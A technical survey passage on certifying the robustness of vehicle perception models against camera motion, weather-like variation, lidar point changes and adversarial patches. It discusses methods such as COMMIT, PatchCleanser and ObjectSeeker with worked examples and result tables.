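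To use such a certificate for brightness or rotation, the vehicle would have to alter each recorded image many times in software. Altering the image can't fully reproduce a change in the camera's position, because the image doesn't contain everything the camera would have recorded from 10 cm further left.

### Moving the camera in front of a flat sign

For a flat object such as a sign or a road marking, geometry supplies the missing view. A point at (u, v) in one image appears in the other at a position whose coordinates are ratios:

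u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉), and similarly for v′.

When a camera moves, its image of a flat surface changes by a mapping called a homography. The mapping is defined by nine numbers, which depend on the camera's movement and the surface's position. Durand and colleagues extended the line-fitting method to homographies and obtained what they describe as the first formal verification of such changes of perspective. They assume that nothing blocks the view of the surface and that the lens distortion is known.

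One study tested 100 images each of digits, everyday photographs and German traffic signs on networks from the verification competition. The verifier proved that turning the camera sideways by up to 5° would not change the label for 25% of the digits and 7% of the photographs. For the traffic signs, the figure was 0% for all six kinds of camera movement tested. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the sign queries. The other sign queries may not all be real failures, because the pixel bounds also include some images that no camera position would produce. Still, the result is not surprising, since the competition's sign classifiers had already proved fragile under tiny pixel changes.

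Results were only slightly better for an aviation network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of the test images against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°. Hard braking can tip a car forward by about a degree, so a road classifier that did no better would be certified on almost no images against this everyday movement.

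### MetaRoom: a camera in a known room

Most road scenes aren't flat, so when the camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones and may cover them. Calculating the new image requires the position and colour of every visible point. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaRoom, a dataset that provides this information. It contains 20 household objects, each on a small table in a simulated room, with a point cloud of the whole room at 2.5 mm spacing.

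If the camera moves by t and rotates by R, a point P in the room appears at the image position (u, v) given by

(u, v, 1) = K R⁻¹(P − t) / D,

where K contains the focal length and the image centre, and D is the point's depth, the third component of R⁻¹(P − t). For a camera moving straight ahead by a distance t, the horizontal part is just

u = fX / (Z − t) + c,

with focal length f, image centre c, sideways position X and distance Z. Take a focal length of 500 pixels and a point on the object, 0.5 m to the side and 2.8 m away. When the camera advances by 10 cm, the point moves outwards by 3.3 pixels. A point on the wall behind, 0.8 m to the side and 4.3 m away, moves by only 2.2. If several points fall on the same pixel, the nearest one determines its colour.

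Hu and colleagues smooth over the camera's position. They draw 1,000 random movements from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, render the image for each and average the classifier's scores. The formula for the certified radius is the same as in pixel smoothing, but the radius is now in metres or degrees. If only two labels receive any score, the radius reaches σ when the correct one averages 84%. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 classifier on 120 test images, at 99% confidence per certificate:

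| Camera movement | Certified range | Accuracy without movement | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

These ranges are large enough to matter on a road. The test camera stood 2.8 m from the centre of the room, so 10 cm is 3.6% of that distance. For a sign 50 m away, 3.6% is 1.8 m, which is more than a car at 50 km/h travels between frames at ten frames per second. Training on images from moved cameras raised certified accuracy for forward movement from 55.8% to 81.7%.

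Each row covers movement along or around only one axis, with a classifier trained and smoothed for that movement. The theorem also allows combined movements, but a single radius must cover them together. A movement of 0.8σ forwards and 0.8σ sideways counts as 1.13σ, so it needs a larger radius than either movement alone.

The main obstacle to using the smoothed classifier in a vehicle is that it needs images from 1,000 camera positions for every prediction. In MetaRoom, software renders them from the point cloud. On a road, rendering them would require a dense, coloured, up-to-date model of the scene, including every moving car. Pure rotation is an exception because a homography relates the two views whatever the scene's shape, so software can calculate the rotated view from the recorded image, except at the edges.

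Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing with a camera on a real robot arm, at 114 test positions. For each kind of movement, they tested ten positions within 1.25 cm or 2.5°. For forward movement, smoothing raised the share of objects classified correctly at all ten from 79.8% to 82.5%. They issued no certificates in this experiment.

### Certificates without a shaking camera

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) moves the rendering from the vehicle to offline certification. The classifier smooths over pixel noise, so it needs only the recorded image at run time. To certify a range of camera movement, the developer renders images at closely spaced camera positions and certifies each with an ℓ2 radius.

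The radii also have to cover the camera positions between renderings. If the spacing is fine enough, each pixel of an in-between image has the same colour as in one of the two neighbouring renderings, A and B. The squared distances from the in-between image to A and to B then add up to the squared distance between A and B, so the smaller is at most half that total. The proof succeeds if every ℓ2 radius exceeds 1/√2 times the largest distance between neighbouring renderings.

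For forward movement of up to 10 mm, this approach certified 39.2% of the images with 3,500 renderings, while the older method, smoothing over camera positions, certified 49.1% with 10,000. At 20 mm the figures were 30.0% and 47.5%. The 49.1% is far below the 81.7% that the older method achieved in 2022 over a range ten times as wide. The comparison presumably used classifiers trained for pixel noise, which would put the older method at a disadvantage.

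A variant needs only the points visible from a single position, which a depth camera could supply, and certified 40.0% at 10 mm. It assumes that hidden points stay behind the visible ones as the camera moves, so it does not cover a pedestrian who comes into view from behind a parked van. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method in the real world, especially for driving, for which they had no suitable outdoor dataset.

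*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* presents a deterministic alternative to smoothing, which bounds each pixel's value over the range of camera movement and passes the bounds to an ordinary verifier. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses a simplified version with one lower and one upper limit per pixel, which ignores that a single movement determines all the pixels. Ladner and colleagues give ±0.00001 as an example of the range. If the unit is the metre, that is 10 micrometres, a ten-thousandth of the range that smoothing certified.

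### Keypoints on a parked aircraft

The camera-motion certificates above concern labels, but a case from aviation concerns position. A network finds 23 marked points on a parked aircraft, and a second program uses them to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the camera. A car could estimate the pose of a vehicle ahead in the same way. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies the network against a joint specification, which limits the errors of all the points together.

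Suppose the pose is acceptable if the errors of two points add up to between −4 and 4 pixels. A verifier that checks each point separately might allow each an error of up to 2 pixels. It would then reject errors of 3 and −3, although they cancel out. Luo and Liu instead search for a combination of point positions that breaks the joint limit, and certify the network if none exists.

Their network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. They started from 200 images and counted only those on which the unperturbed error was acceptable. The column headings give the permitted error in angle and in the least restricted direction, presumably depth:

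| Change to the image | 10°, 20 m | 5°, 10 m | 2°, 4 m | 1°, 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±2 levels | 99.0% | 100.0% | 63.7% | 7.2% |
| Contrast, ±1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 64.7% | 8.2% |
| Four objects beside the aircraft | 97.0% | 98.0% | 62.1% | 7.2% |
| One object overlapping the aircraft | 95.4% | 93.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Four objects overlapping the aircraft | 51.6% | 46.8% | 20.9% | 1.9% |

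Checking the points separately certified between 31% and 56% of images at the loosest tolerance and none at the others. The joint method is clearly better, but a tolerance of 20 m would be useless for following a car. At 2 m, only 97 of the 200 images were acceptable before any change, and the verifier certified seven of them for brightness. Random tests found no failure on 86 of the 97, so anywhere from 7% to 89% of the 97 could be robust.

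For the rows with added objects, Luo and Liu paste an object such as a person or a vehicle into a copy of the photograph, and the perturbation set contains all blends of the original and the copies. Since the weights of a blend add up to one, a set built from four copies doesn't contain the image in which all four objects are fully visible at once. It also doesn't contain an image with a pasted person moved one pixel to the left. The added objects are solid only in the copies themselves, which one could check by running the network on each. The proof adds coverage only of images with transparent objects, which no camera will record.

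Blending suits brightness much better, although it isn't exact near saturation. If brightness increases by two levels, a pixel at 254 can rise only to 255. Halfway through the change, the blend gives 254.5, but a real increase of one level would give 255.

### Sets drawn by a generator

When no formula for g is known, a developer can train a generator network to produce the variation. The generator turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Connecting it to the perception network gives one larger network, and the verifier covers a range of latent variables as it would a range of μ and ν.

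In the competition's cGAN benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead, at up to 64 × 64 pixels. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays within a range slightly wider than that of the requested distances. Because there are only five inputs, verifiers can handle such queries even though the largest networks have 68 million parameters.

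A proof of this kind covers only images the generator can produce. If the training images contained no trailers, the generator may never produce one, and even a proof over its entire latent space would not cover trailers. In the benchmark, the discriminator estimates the distance and was trained alongside the generator, so the two networks can also share a mistake. If the generator draws vehicles at 20 m too large and the discriminator has learned to map that size to 20 m, the proof succeeds but the distance estimate is wrong on the road.

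The developer can measure part of the gap by photographing the same scenes in dry and wet weather, keeping these pairs out of training, and searching for the latent variables that bring the generated wet image closest to the real one. The remaining difference is how far the real image lies outside the set. One could then try to certify a norm ball of that size around every generated image, but the ball will probably be too large if the generator misses fine texture. The benchmark includes no such comparison. Its discriminator scores how real an image looks, but the property doesn't use that score, which would be weak evidence anyway because the discriminator was trained against the same generator.

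Smoothing can also use noise that follows learned or semantic variation. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) labels the parts of faces and compares noise along semantic directions with isotropic noise, which is equal in all directions. At σ = 0.5, the certified overlap between predicted and true regions was 57.4% for semantic noise and 5.4% for isotropic noise. The semantic guarantee covers a narrower kind of change, and faces are very different from road scenes.

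### Effects without a validated formula

Fog comes closest to having a usable g. A standard formula mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog, and the share of the original colour that remains falls exponentially with distance. If 5% remains at 100 m, 22% remains at 50 m. Fog density is then the only parameter. However, the verifier needs the distance of every pixel, as in MetaRoom, and the formula leaves out the glow around headlamps.

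Durand and colleagues say that geometric transformations cannot capture snow or lens flare. Snow changes the surfaces in the scene as well as the air in front of them. A sign should keep its label under a little snow but has no readable label once snow covers it completely, so the developer would also have to decide at what point the correct answer changes. Reflections on a wet road depend on the depth of the water and on lamps that may be outside the picture, so two photographs of the same street in the same rain can differ in ways that the dry image does not determine.

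This approach doesn't apply to new objects, because no parameter gradually turns an empty crossing into one with a child on it. The detector's output should also change when the child appears, so a certificate that the output stays the same would prove that the detector fails.

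## Lidar and camera fusion: certifying 3D detection in simulation

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar. A lidar scan, unlike an image, is an unordered set of points in space. The number of points can vary from scan to scan, so a norm ball can't represent missing returns.

### Certificates for single objects

PointNet, an early network for point clouds, applies the same small network to every point and then keeps the largest value of each feature, so the order of the points doesn't affect the result. But this last step is hard to verify, because the usual bounds are too loose for a maximum over thousands of values.

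Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, introduced 3DCertify, a verifier with a tighter bound for this maximum. The verifier covers changes that move all the points together, such as a rotation by θ about the vertical axis, which takes a point from (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). As θ varies, the point follows a curve, which 3DCertify replaces with a tangent, bounding the error. For a point at (1, 1), in metres, and rotations of up to 90° either way, the error bound runs from −2.5 to 1.2 metres in each coordinate. For rotations of up to 1°, the error is below 0.2 mm, so narrow ranges are much easier to verify.

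3DCertify certified 95.7% of the point clouds, each representing a single object such as an aeroplane, for rotations of up to 60° either way. *3DeformRS* (2022) reports that 3DCertify certifies far less when the clouds contain more points, and instead uses randomized smoothing to certify four types of classifier.

Added and missing points need another approach. PointGuard, a method from 2021, classifies many small random subsets of the points and takes a majority vote. Suppose an object has 1,000 points and each subset contains 16. About 15% of the subsets will include at least one of any given ten points. If those ten points go missing, the winning label loses at most about 15% of the votes, so it still wins if it led by more than 15 percentage points.

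These certificates don't extend directly to a detector on the road. The detector has to find each object in a scan of more than 100,000 points, and a random subset containing 1% of the scan has a 61% chance of missing a pedestrian who appears as only 50 points. Many detectors also sort the points into cells before the network processes them, so a tiny shift across a cell boundary can change the network's input abruptly. 3DCertify rotates the points already recorded, but when a real car turns, the laser beams hit different parts of it.

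### How COMMIT certifies a turning car

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify detectors that combine a camera image with a lidar scan. The perturbation set contains every view of one simulated scene as the car ahead turns by up to 30° either way, or as its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. They aim to prove that the smoothed detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that its 3D box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one.

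COMMIT adds smoothing noise to the pixels and lidar coordinates, not to the angle or distance. As with pixel-wise smoothing for camera motion, the developer renders the scene at closely spaced positions and uses the noise to cover the gaps between them. COMMIT divides the 60° range of angles into 600 intervals and the 5-metre range of distances into 500. It runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies in each interval, which comes to 600,000 copies for one turning car.

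The smoothed detector outputs the median over the noisy copies. Let M₁ be the largest ℓ2 change in the image within an interval, M₂ the largest change in the scan, and σ₁ and σ₂ the corresponding noise levels. The combined change, in standard deviations, is

d = √((M₁/σ₁)² + (M₂/σ₂)²).

The median confidence anywhere in the interval is at least the Φ(−d) percentile of the confidence at the rendered position. If both noise levels are 0.25 and the image changes by 0.15 and the scan by 0.20, then d = 1 and the percentile is the 16th. The detector then passes if the 16th percentile of its confidence is at least 0.8 in every interval, after allowing for sampling error.

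The same calculation gives a range for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its direction. COMMIT then bounds the IoU by outlining all the possible boxes, seen from above, and subtracting the part of the outlined area outside the true box.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose the car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and only the centre of the predicted box is uncertain, by 20 cm in each horizontal direction. The outline measures 4.4 × 2.4 metres, of which 2.56 square metres lie outside the true box. The bound on the overlap is 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 square metres, which gives an IoU of 5.44 / 10.56, or 0.52. The worst box that can occur has an IoU of 0.75.

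### An assumption about the gaps

The proof needs the largest change within each interval, but COMMIT measures only the change between the interval's two ends. Huang and colleagues assume that no two positions inside a small interval differ by more than the ends do. They call this hard to prove and support it with measurements on random pairs of images. They show no such measurements for lidar scans, where the assumption seems less safe. For example, a car's thin aerial might reflect a laser beam only in the middle of an interval. At both ends the beam would hit the wall behind the car, so comparing the ends would miss a jump of several metres in the measured distance.

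Jumps that the comparison does detect can also prevent certification. With 1,000 copies in each of 600 intervals, a certificate is statistically possible only if d is below about 2.35. At a noise level of 0.25, that limits the change in the whole scan to about 0.6 metres, assuming that the coordinates are in metres. When a car turns, a beam that had hit its edge can instead hit a wall 5 metres further away, and that single point exceeds the limit. If the computation followed the theorem, none of the certified scenes contained such a jump, although real scans often would.

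### When does fusion help?

Huang and colleagues generated 62 scenes for each kind of movement in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared a camera detector (MonoCon), a lidar detector (SECOND) and two fusion detectors. Huang, Chu and colleagues added a third fusion detector, MVX-Net, in the version of *COMMIT* published at the AAAI conference in 2025. CLOCs combines the candidate boxes from SECOND with those from a camera detector, while FocalsConv and MVX-Net merge image and lidar features inside the network. The table gives the share of scenes certified for confidence first and for IoU second:

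| Detector | Sensors | Turns up to 20° | Turns up to 30° | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% / 0% | at most 94% / 0% | 85% / 0% |

(The paper gives 99.71% for MVX-Net's confidence at 30°. This can't be right, because a search found failures of the same smoothed detector in 6% of the scenes.)

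The abstract reports an advantage of up to 48.39% for fusion. That number matches the IoU result for CLOCs when the distance varies up to 13, 14 or 15 metres, where neither single-sensor detector has any certified scenes. CLOCs has a larger lead elsewhere in the table, at 53 points for turns of up to 30°.

For turns of up to 20°, CLOCs loses its advantage in IoU. SECOND is certified in every scene and CLOCs in only 69%, even though CLOCs contains SECOND. Doubling the noise reduced SECOND's result to 0%, and another table in the preprint also gives 0% for 15 of the scenes, without explanation. For turns of up to 25°, lowering the confidence threshold to 0.5 raises SECOND's certified share from 0% to 100%, compared with 68% for CLOCs.

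Part of fusion's apparent advantage comes from the certification bounds. Huang and colleagues also searched for failures at 5,000 closely spaced distances between 10 and 15 metres. SECOND and CLOCs, both smoothed, each kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in 81% of the scenes. The 48-point gap in this setting therefore reflects what could be proved with COMMIT, as the two models performed equally in the search. MVX-Net passed the search in every scene for both kinds of movement but had no certified IoU. Turns of up to 30° were the only setting in which CLOCs also did better than SECOND in the search, by 98% to 55%.

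A vehicle needs both confidence and IoU to hold in the same scene. For turns of up to 30°, only CLOCs has any scenes certified for IoU. 50% of its scenes pass on confidence and 53% on IoU, so between 3% and 50% could pass on both.

### From the simulator to the road

The scenes differ in the colour of the car and in whether buildings and pedestrians are present, but they are all set in the same 15 places in one simulated town. The detectors' training images came from the same town. All five detectors reached an average precision of 100% on simulated test data. On real KITTI scenes of moderate difficulty, MonoCon reached 19% and the other four between 78% and 86%. A certificate for a simulated scene does not cover the errors that lowered average precision on the real scenes.

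The certified distances are also short. A vehicle that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop. The experiment ended at 15 metres because all the detectors became much worse there. The certificates could help with a car that the vehicle is already following closely, but they don't show that it would detect a stationary car in time to stop.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for the smoothed detector, which can be worse than the original. Even the smaller noise level, 0.25, moves each lidar coordinate by about 25 cm, over ten times the 2 cm range error in the earlier lidar example. For turns of up to 20°, the search found no case where the original CLOCs lost confidence, but the smoothed version failed in half the scenes.

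### Points that appear, vanish or move

COMMIT keeps the number of lidar points fixed, so its certificates don't cover added or missing points. Recent tests suggest this is a serious gap. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari changed half of the points on each detected object in KITTI scans. Moving randomly chosen points towards the object's centre reduced mAP to about 75% of its original value, and removing the outermost points reduced it to less than half. When the points were chosen at random, adding points did more damage than removing them.

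Besides weather, other vehicles' lidars can cause such changes by adding points, and a passing leaf could do so by hiding half a car. But the tests were synthetic and altered only the objects, whereas weather affects the whole scan. They therefore don't measure how well the detectors would cope with real fog or snow.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested two older and two newer detectors with deliberate attacks. The table shows the relative loss of average precision for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on nuScenes, a public driving dataset:

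| Detector | Original mAP, all classes | Points added | Points removed | Points shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9% | 37% | 18% | 24% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0% | 22% | 32% | 86% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9% | 55% | 41% | 39% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5% | 32% | 35% | 82% |

The most accurate detector, FocalFormer3D, lost most of its precision when the attack shifted points. PointPillars and PillarNeSt withstood shifts better. They group points into vertical columns, which makes them less sensitive to exact positions. Chandorkar and colleagues link the same coarse grouping to the two detectors' weakness against added points. Shift attacks were about as effective on objects within 20 metres as on distant ones, so a dense cluster of points gave an object little protection.

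These attacks used the detectors' internal calculations to choose harmful changes, and random disturbances would usually do less damage. An attack without that information reduced precision by at most 3% on nuScenes. The larger losses from the informed attacks still show that small rearrangements of points can hide a pedestrian, and neither COMMIT nor 3DCertify covers such rearrangements.

### A lidar detector without a neural network

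In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) avoid having to verify a network by using Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm. They reviewed four fatal crashes of automated vehicles with available investigation reports. In three, the software had not detected the obstacle, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian whom it could not classify consistently. They argue that a vehicle needs to know where an obstacle is, but not what it is, to avoid a collision.

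The lidar sends out beams at different angles. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the ground, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

Suppose two beams hit a vertical obstacle on flat ground. The slope between successive points is 0° on the ground, α between the last ground point and the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope, α and 90° − α, add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the algorithm must detect the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection requires α to exceed 10°. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping ground, leaning or raised obstacles, and errors in the measured range.

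Detection is therefore guaranteed only above a minimum obstacle height, which increases with distance. The example lidar has 64 beams spread over 20°. If the beams were evenly spaced, two would hit any vertical obstacle at least 22 cm tall at 20 metres. At 60 metres the obstacle would have to be about 66 cm tall, so the guarantee would not cover a person lying on the road.

Unlike a local certificate, this proof applies to every scene that meets its conditions. Every beam must return from the first solid surface it hits, which excludes fog, rain, smoke and dust, as well as very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it (17 cm at 75 metres), and at least one beam must reach the ground in front of it. For the example lidar, this last condition excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, so the vehicle needs extra sensors to cover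 that range.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split in two, which left no misses. Many of these obstacles are the same object in successive frames. If each scene is instead counted as one trial, 16 successes out of 16 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss in up to 17% of scenes.

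The geometric algorithm cannot tell a pedestrian from a cardboard box, read a sign or see the colour of a traffic light. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest running it beside a neural network to catch obstacles that the network misses. *Perception Simplex* (2022) builds such a system, but notes that the proof doesn't cover the steps that reduce false positives or outline individual obstacles. A guarantee against missed obstacles doesn't limit false alarms. If the vehicle brakes for every obstacle that only the geometric algorithm reports, a cloud of spray could stop it on a motorway.

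## Stickers on signs and scenes: certified defenses against patches

A sticker on a stop sign changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them completely. Norm balls describe this badly. An ℓ∞ ball that contains a black sticker on a white background needs an ε equal to the full pixel range, and then it contains every possible image. Researchers therefore define the perturbation set by a patch, a region of bounded size whose pixels the attacker may set freely. Each image in the set has the form

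x′ = r · x + (1 − r) · z,

where r is 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it, and z can be anything. The attacker also chooses where the patch goes.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) argues that a patch is closer to a physical attack than a change to the whole image is, because an attacker with stickers or paint controls only the object they modify. A certificate for a square patch covers every shape that fits inside the square. It also covers colours that no printer can reproduce, so in this respect it assumes a stronger attacker than a real one.

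### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

Early defenses tried to find the patch and remove it. Digital Watermarking looked for regions where small pixel changes had an unusually large effect on the classifier's loss, and masked them. Local Gradient Smoothing darkened pixels that differed sharply from their neighbours. Chiang and colleagues attacked both on ImageNet, first ignoring the defense and then taking it into account when computing the patch:

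| Defense | Patch (pixels) | Accuracy, attack ignores the defense | Accuracy, attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital Watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

These attackers could place the patch only in a corner of the image, so they were weaker than the threat model above allows.

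The same paper introduced the first certified defense against patches, which uses interval bounds. The verifier lets every pixel inside the patch range from 0 to 1, fixes all other pixels, and propagates these intervals through the network. It repeats this for every possible patch location and keeps the worst margin. A 32 × 32 patch has 193² = 37,249 possible locations in a 224 × 224 image, so the method suits only small images.

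### Masks that must cover the patch

Masking defenses need far fewer runs. Suppose an image is ten columns wide and the patch at most two. Three masks, over columns 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10, guarantee that one of them covers the whole patch, because any two neighbouring columns lie inside one of the masks.

Suppose also that the classifier outputs "stop" for the clean image under each mask. When an attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it produces the same masked image as before, so the classifier still outputs "stop" for that image. The attacker may control the other two outputs. If all three agree, the label must be "stop"; otherwise, the software can raise an alarm.

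PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, recovers the label instead by adding a second mask. Suppose the patch lies in columns 5 and 6 and makes the classifier output "yield" under the first mask. Adding the middle mask hides the patch and changes the output to "stop", so the method rejects "yield". Under the middle mask, the output is "stop" from the start and stays the same whichever second mask the software adds. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair, six combinations in this example.

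The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than expected. For example, a patch over columns 3–5 doesn't fit inside any of the three masks. *CertMask* (2025) constructs mask sets that provably cover the patch, and the computation needed for certification grows only linearly, but it leaves patches of unknown size to future work. A mask may also hide the part of a sign that identifies it, in which case even the clean image fails the test. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm guarantee to some of these images, including some that the classifier gets wrong.

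These proofs start from a clean image with a known label, but a vehicle may photograph a sign that already has a sticker on it. *MRCert* (2026) uses masks to certify samples that already contain a patch.

### Small receptive fields and PatchCURE

Another approach restricts how far the influence of the patch can spread inside the network. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring fields s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

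⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction. BagNet, a network designed with small receptive fields, has a version with r = 33 and s = 8, which turns a 416 × 416 image into 48 × 48 features. A 32-pixel patch can affect 8 × 8 = 64 of these 2,304 features. If each feature cast one vote for a label, the patch could move at most 64 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 128 votes would be safe. In the standard ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, and a patch could affect every feature.

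*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the computation and accuracy of the two approaches. PatchCleanser loses only about one point of clean accuracy on ImageNet, but masking defenses of this kind can need 10 to 100 times the computation of an ordinary classifier. PatchGuard, an early defense with small receptive fields, needs little extra computation but reaches only 54.6% clean accuracy, while ordinary networks exceed 80%.

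PatchCURE combines the two by splitting the network. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once. The software then masks their features instead of the image, and only the later layers run again for each mask. If the split comes at the end of the network, the repeated part is tiny and the defense runs about as fast as an undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image is then more than 18 points higher than that of earlier fast defenses. If the split comes at the beginning, PatchCURE becomes PatchCleanser, which is more accurate but slower. A developer can choose any split in between to suit the vehicle's computer.

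### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

Detectors are harder to protect because the attacker can make an object vanish from the list of detections. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector beside a BagNet that produces an objectness map, which marks where an object of any class seems to be present. The software matches these marks to the detector's boxes and raises an alarm if a large cluster falls outside them. If the detector reports a box where the map is empty, the software keeps the box, so the weaker BagNet can miss objects without making the detector's output worse.

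The certificate depends on a limit to how much a patch can change the map. The software sets all negative feature values to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the affected features to zero. The verifier sets the affected features to zero for every patch location. If a large enough cluster always remains inside the object's box, the software will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm.

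The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. It doesn't protect the class label, because a box labelled "car" can explain the marks a pedestrian produces. It also doesn't prevent false objects. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a second, robust classifier, but describe this as an empirical defense.

The evaluation used 500 KITTI images, resized to 224 × 740 pixels, with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. Certified recall is the share of labelled objects for which the certificate holds. With YOLOv4 set to find 80% of objects in clean images, certified recall was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for patches close to it and 2.1% for patches on top of it. The defense lowered average precision on clean images from 93.1% to 92.4%. Processing an image on two graphics processors took 56 milliseconds, almost the same as for YOLOv4 alone.

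False alarms are a bigger problem for driving. DetectorGuard raised one on 1.7% of clean images. At ten frames per second, that rate would average one false alarm every six seconds, though they would probably come in bursts.

### ObjectSeeker: looking at half the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to know the patch's size in advance. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs an ordinary detector on each side of every line, with the other side blacked out. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the full image. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it, so the detector is likely to find an object in at least one patch-free run unless the patch covers most of that object.

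The runs produce many duplicate boxes. The software discards a box from a half image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box. The attacker may control the full-image boxes, so the proof must allow for the worst full-image box that could cause a deletion.

Suppose a pedestrian measures 40 × 100 pixels and has a patch on the chest. The detector finds the legs in the lower half of the image and draws a 40 × 60 box around them, entirely inside the true box. The software deletes this box only if a full-image box covers more than 0.6 × 2,400 = 1,440 pixels of it, which is 36% of the pedestrian. Either way, the output contains a box that has the right class and covers more than 36% of the pedestrian.

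In most of their experiments, Xiang and colleagues require only that the final box overlap the object at all, which is a very weak guarantee. An attacker could make the detector report a "pedestrian" that fills the entire image. The software would then discard the accurate box around the legs as a duplicate. The guarantee would still hold, but the vehicle would not have the pedestrian's location. A stricter variant guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against distant patches. With YOLOR, a more recent YOLO detector, this variant certified 48.3% of objects in Pascal VOC and 37.8% in COCO.

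The next table compares the two defenses, both using the YOLOR detector, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. A "far" patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's width and height, and an "over" patch touches the object's box. Clean recall is 80% for KITTI and VOC and 60% for COCO.

| Dataset | Defense | Average precision, undefended → defended | Certified recall: far | Close | Over |
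|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 93.2% → 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.2% → 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker | 94.3% → 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Pascal VOC | DetectorGuard | 94.3% → 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 70.3% → 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 70.3% → 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

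The guarantee behind the ObjectSeeker figures also covers the object's class. On KITTI, certified recall for far patches is higher than clean recall because any overlap counts for the certificate, while clean recall requires an IoU of 0.5.

When the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the VOC images, certified recall hardly changed for far and close patches but fell for patches over the object. The shape of the patch made little difference. Requiring more than a minimal overlap lowered certified recall much more when the patch was over the object. Averaged over all possible overlap requirements, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and only 4.4% for patches over the object.

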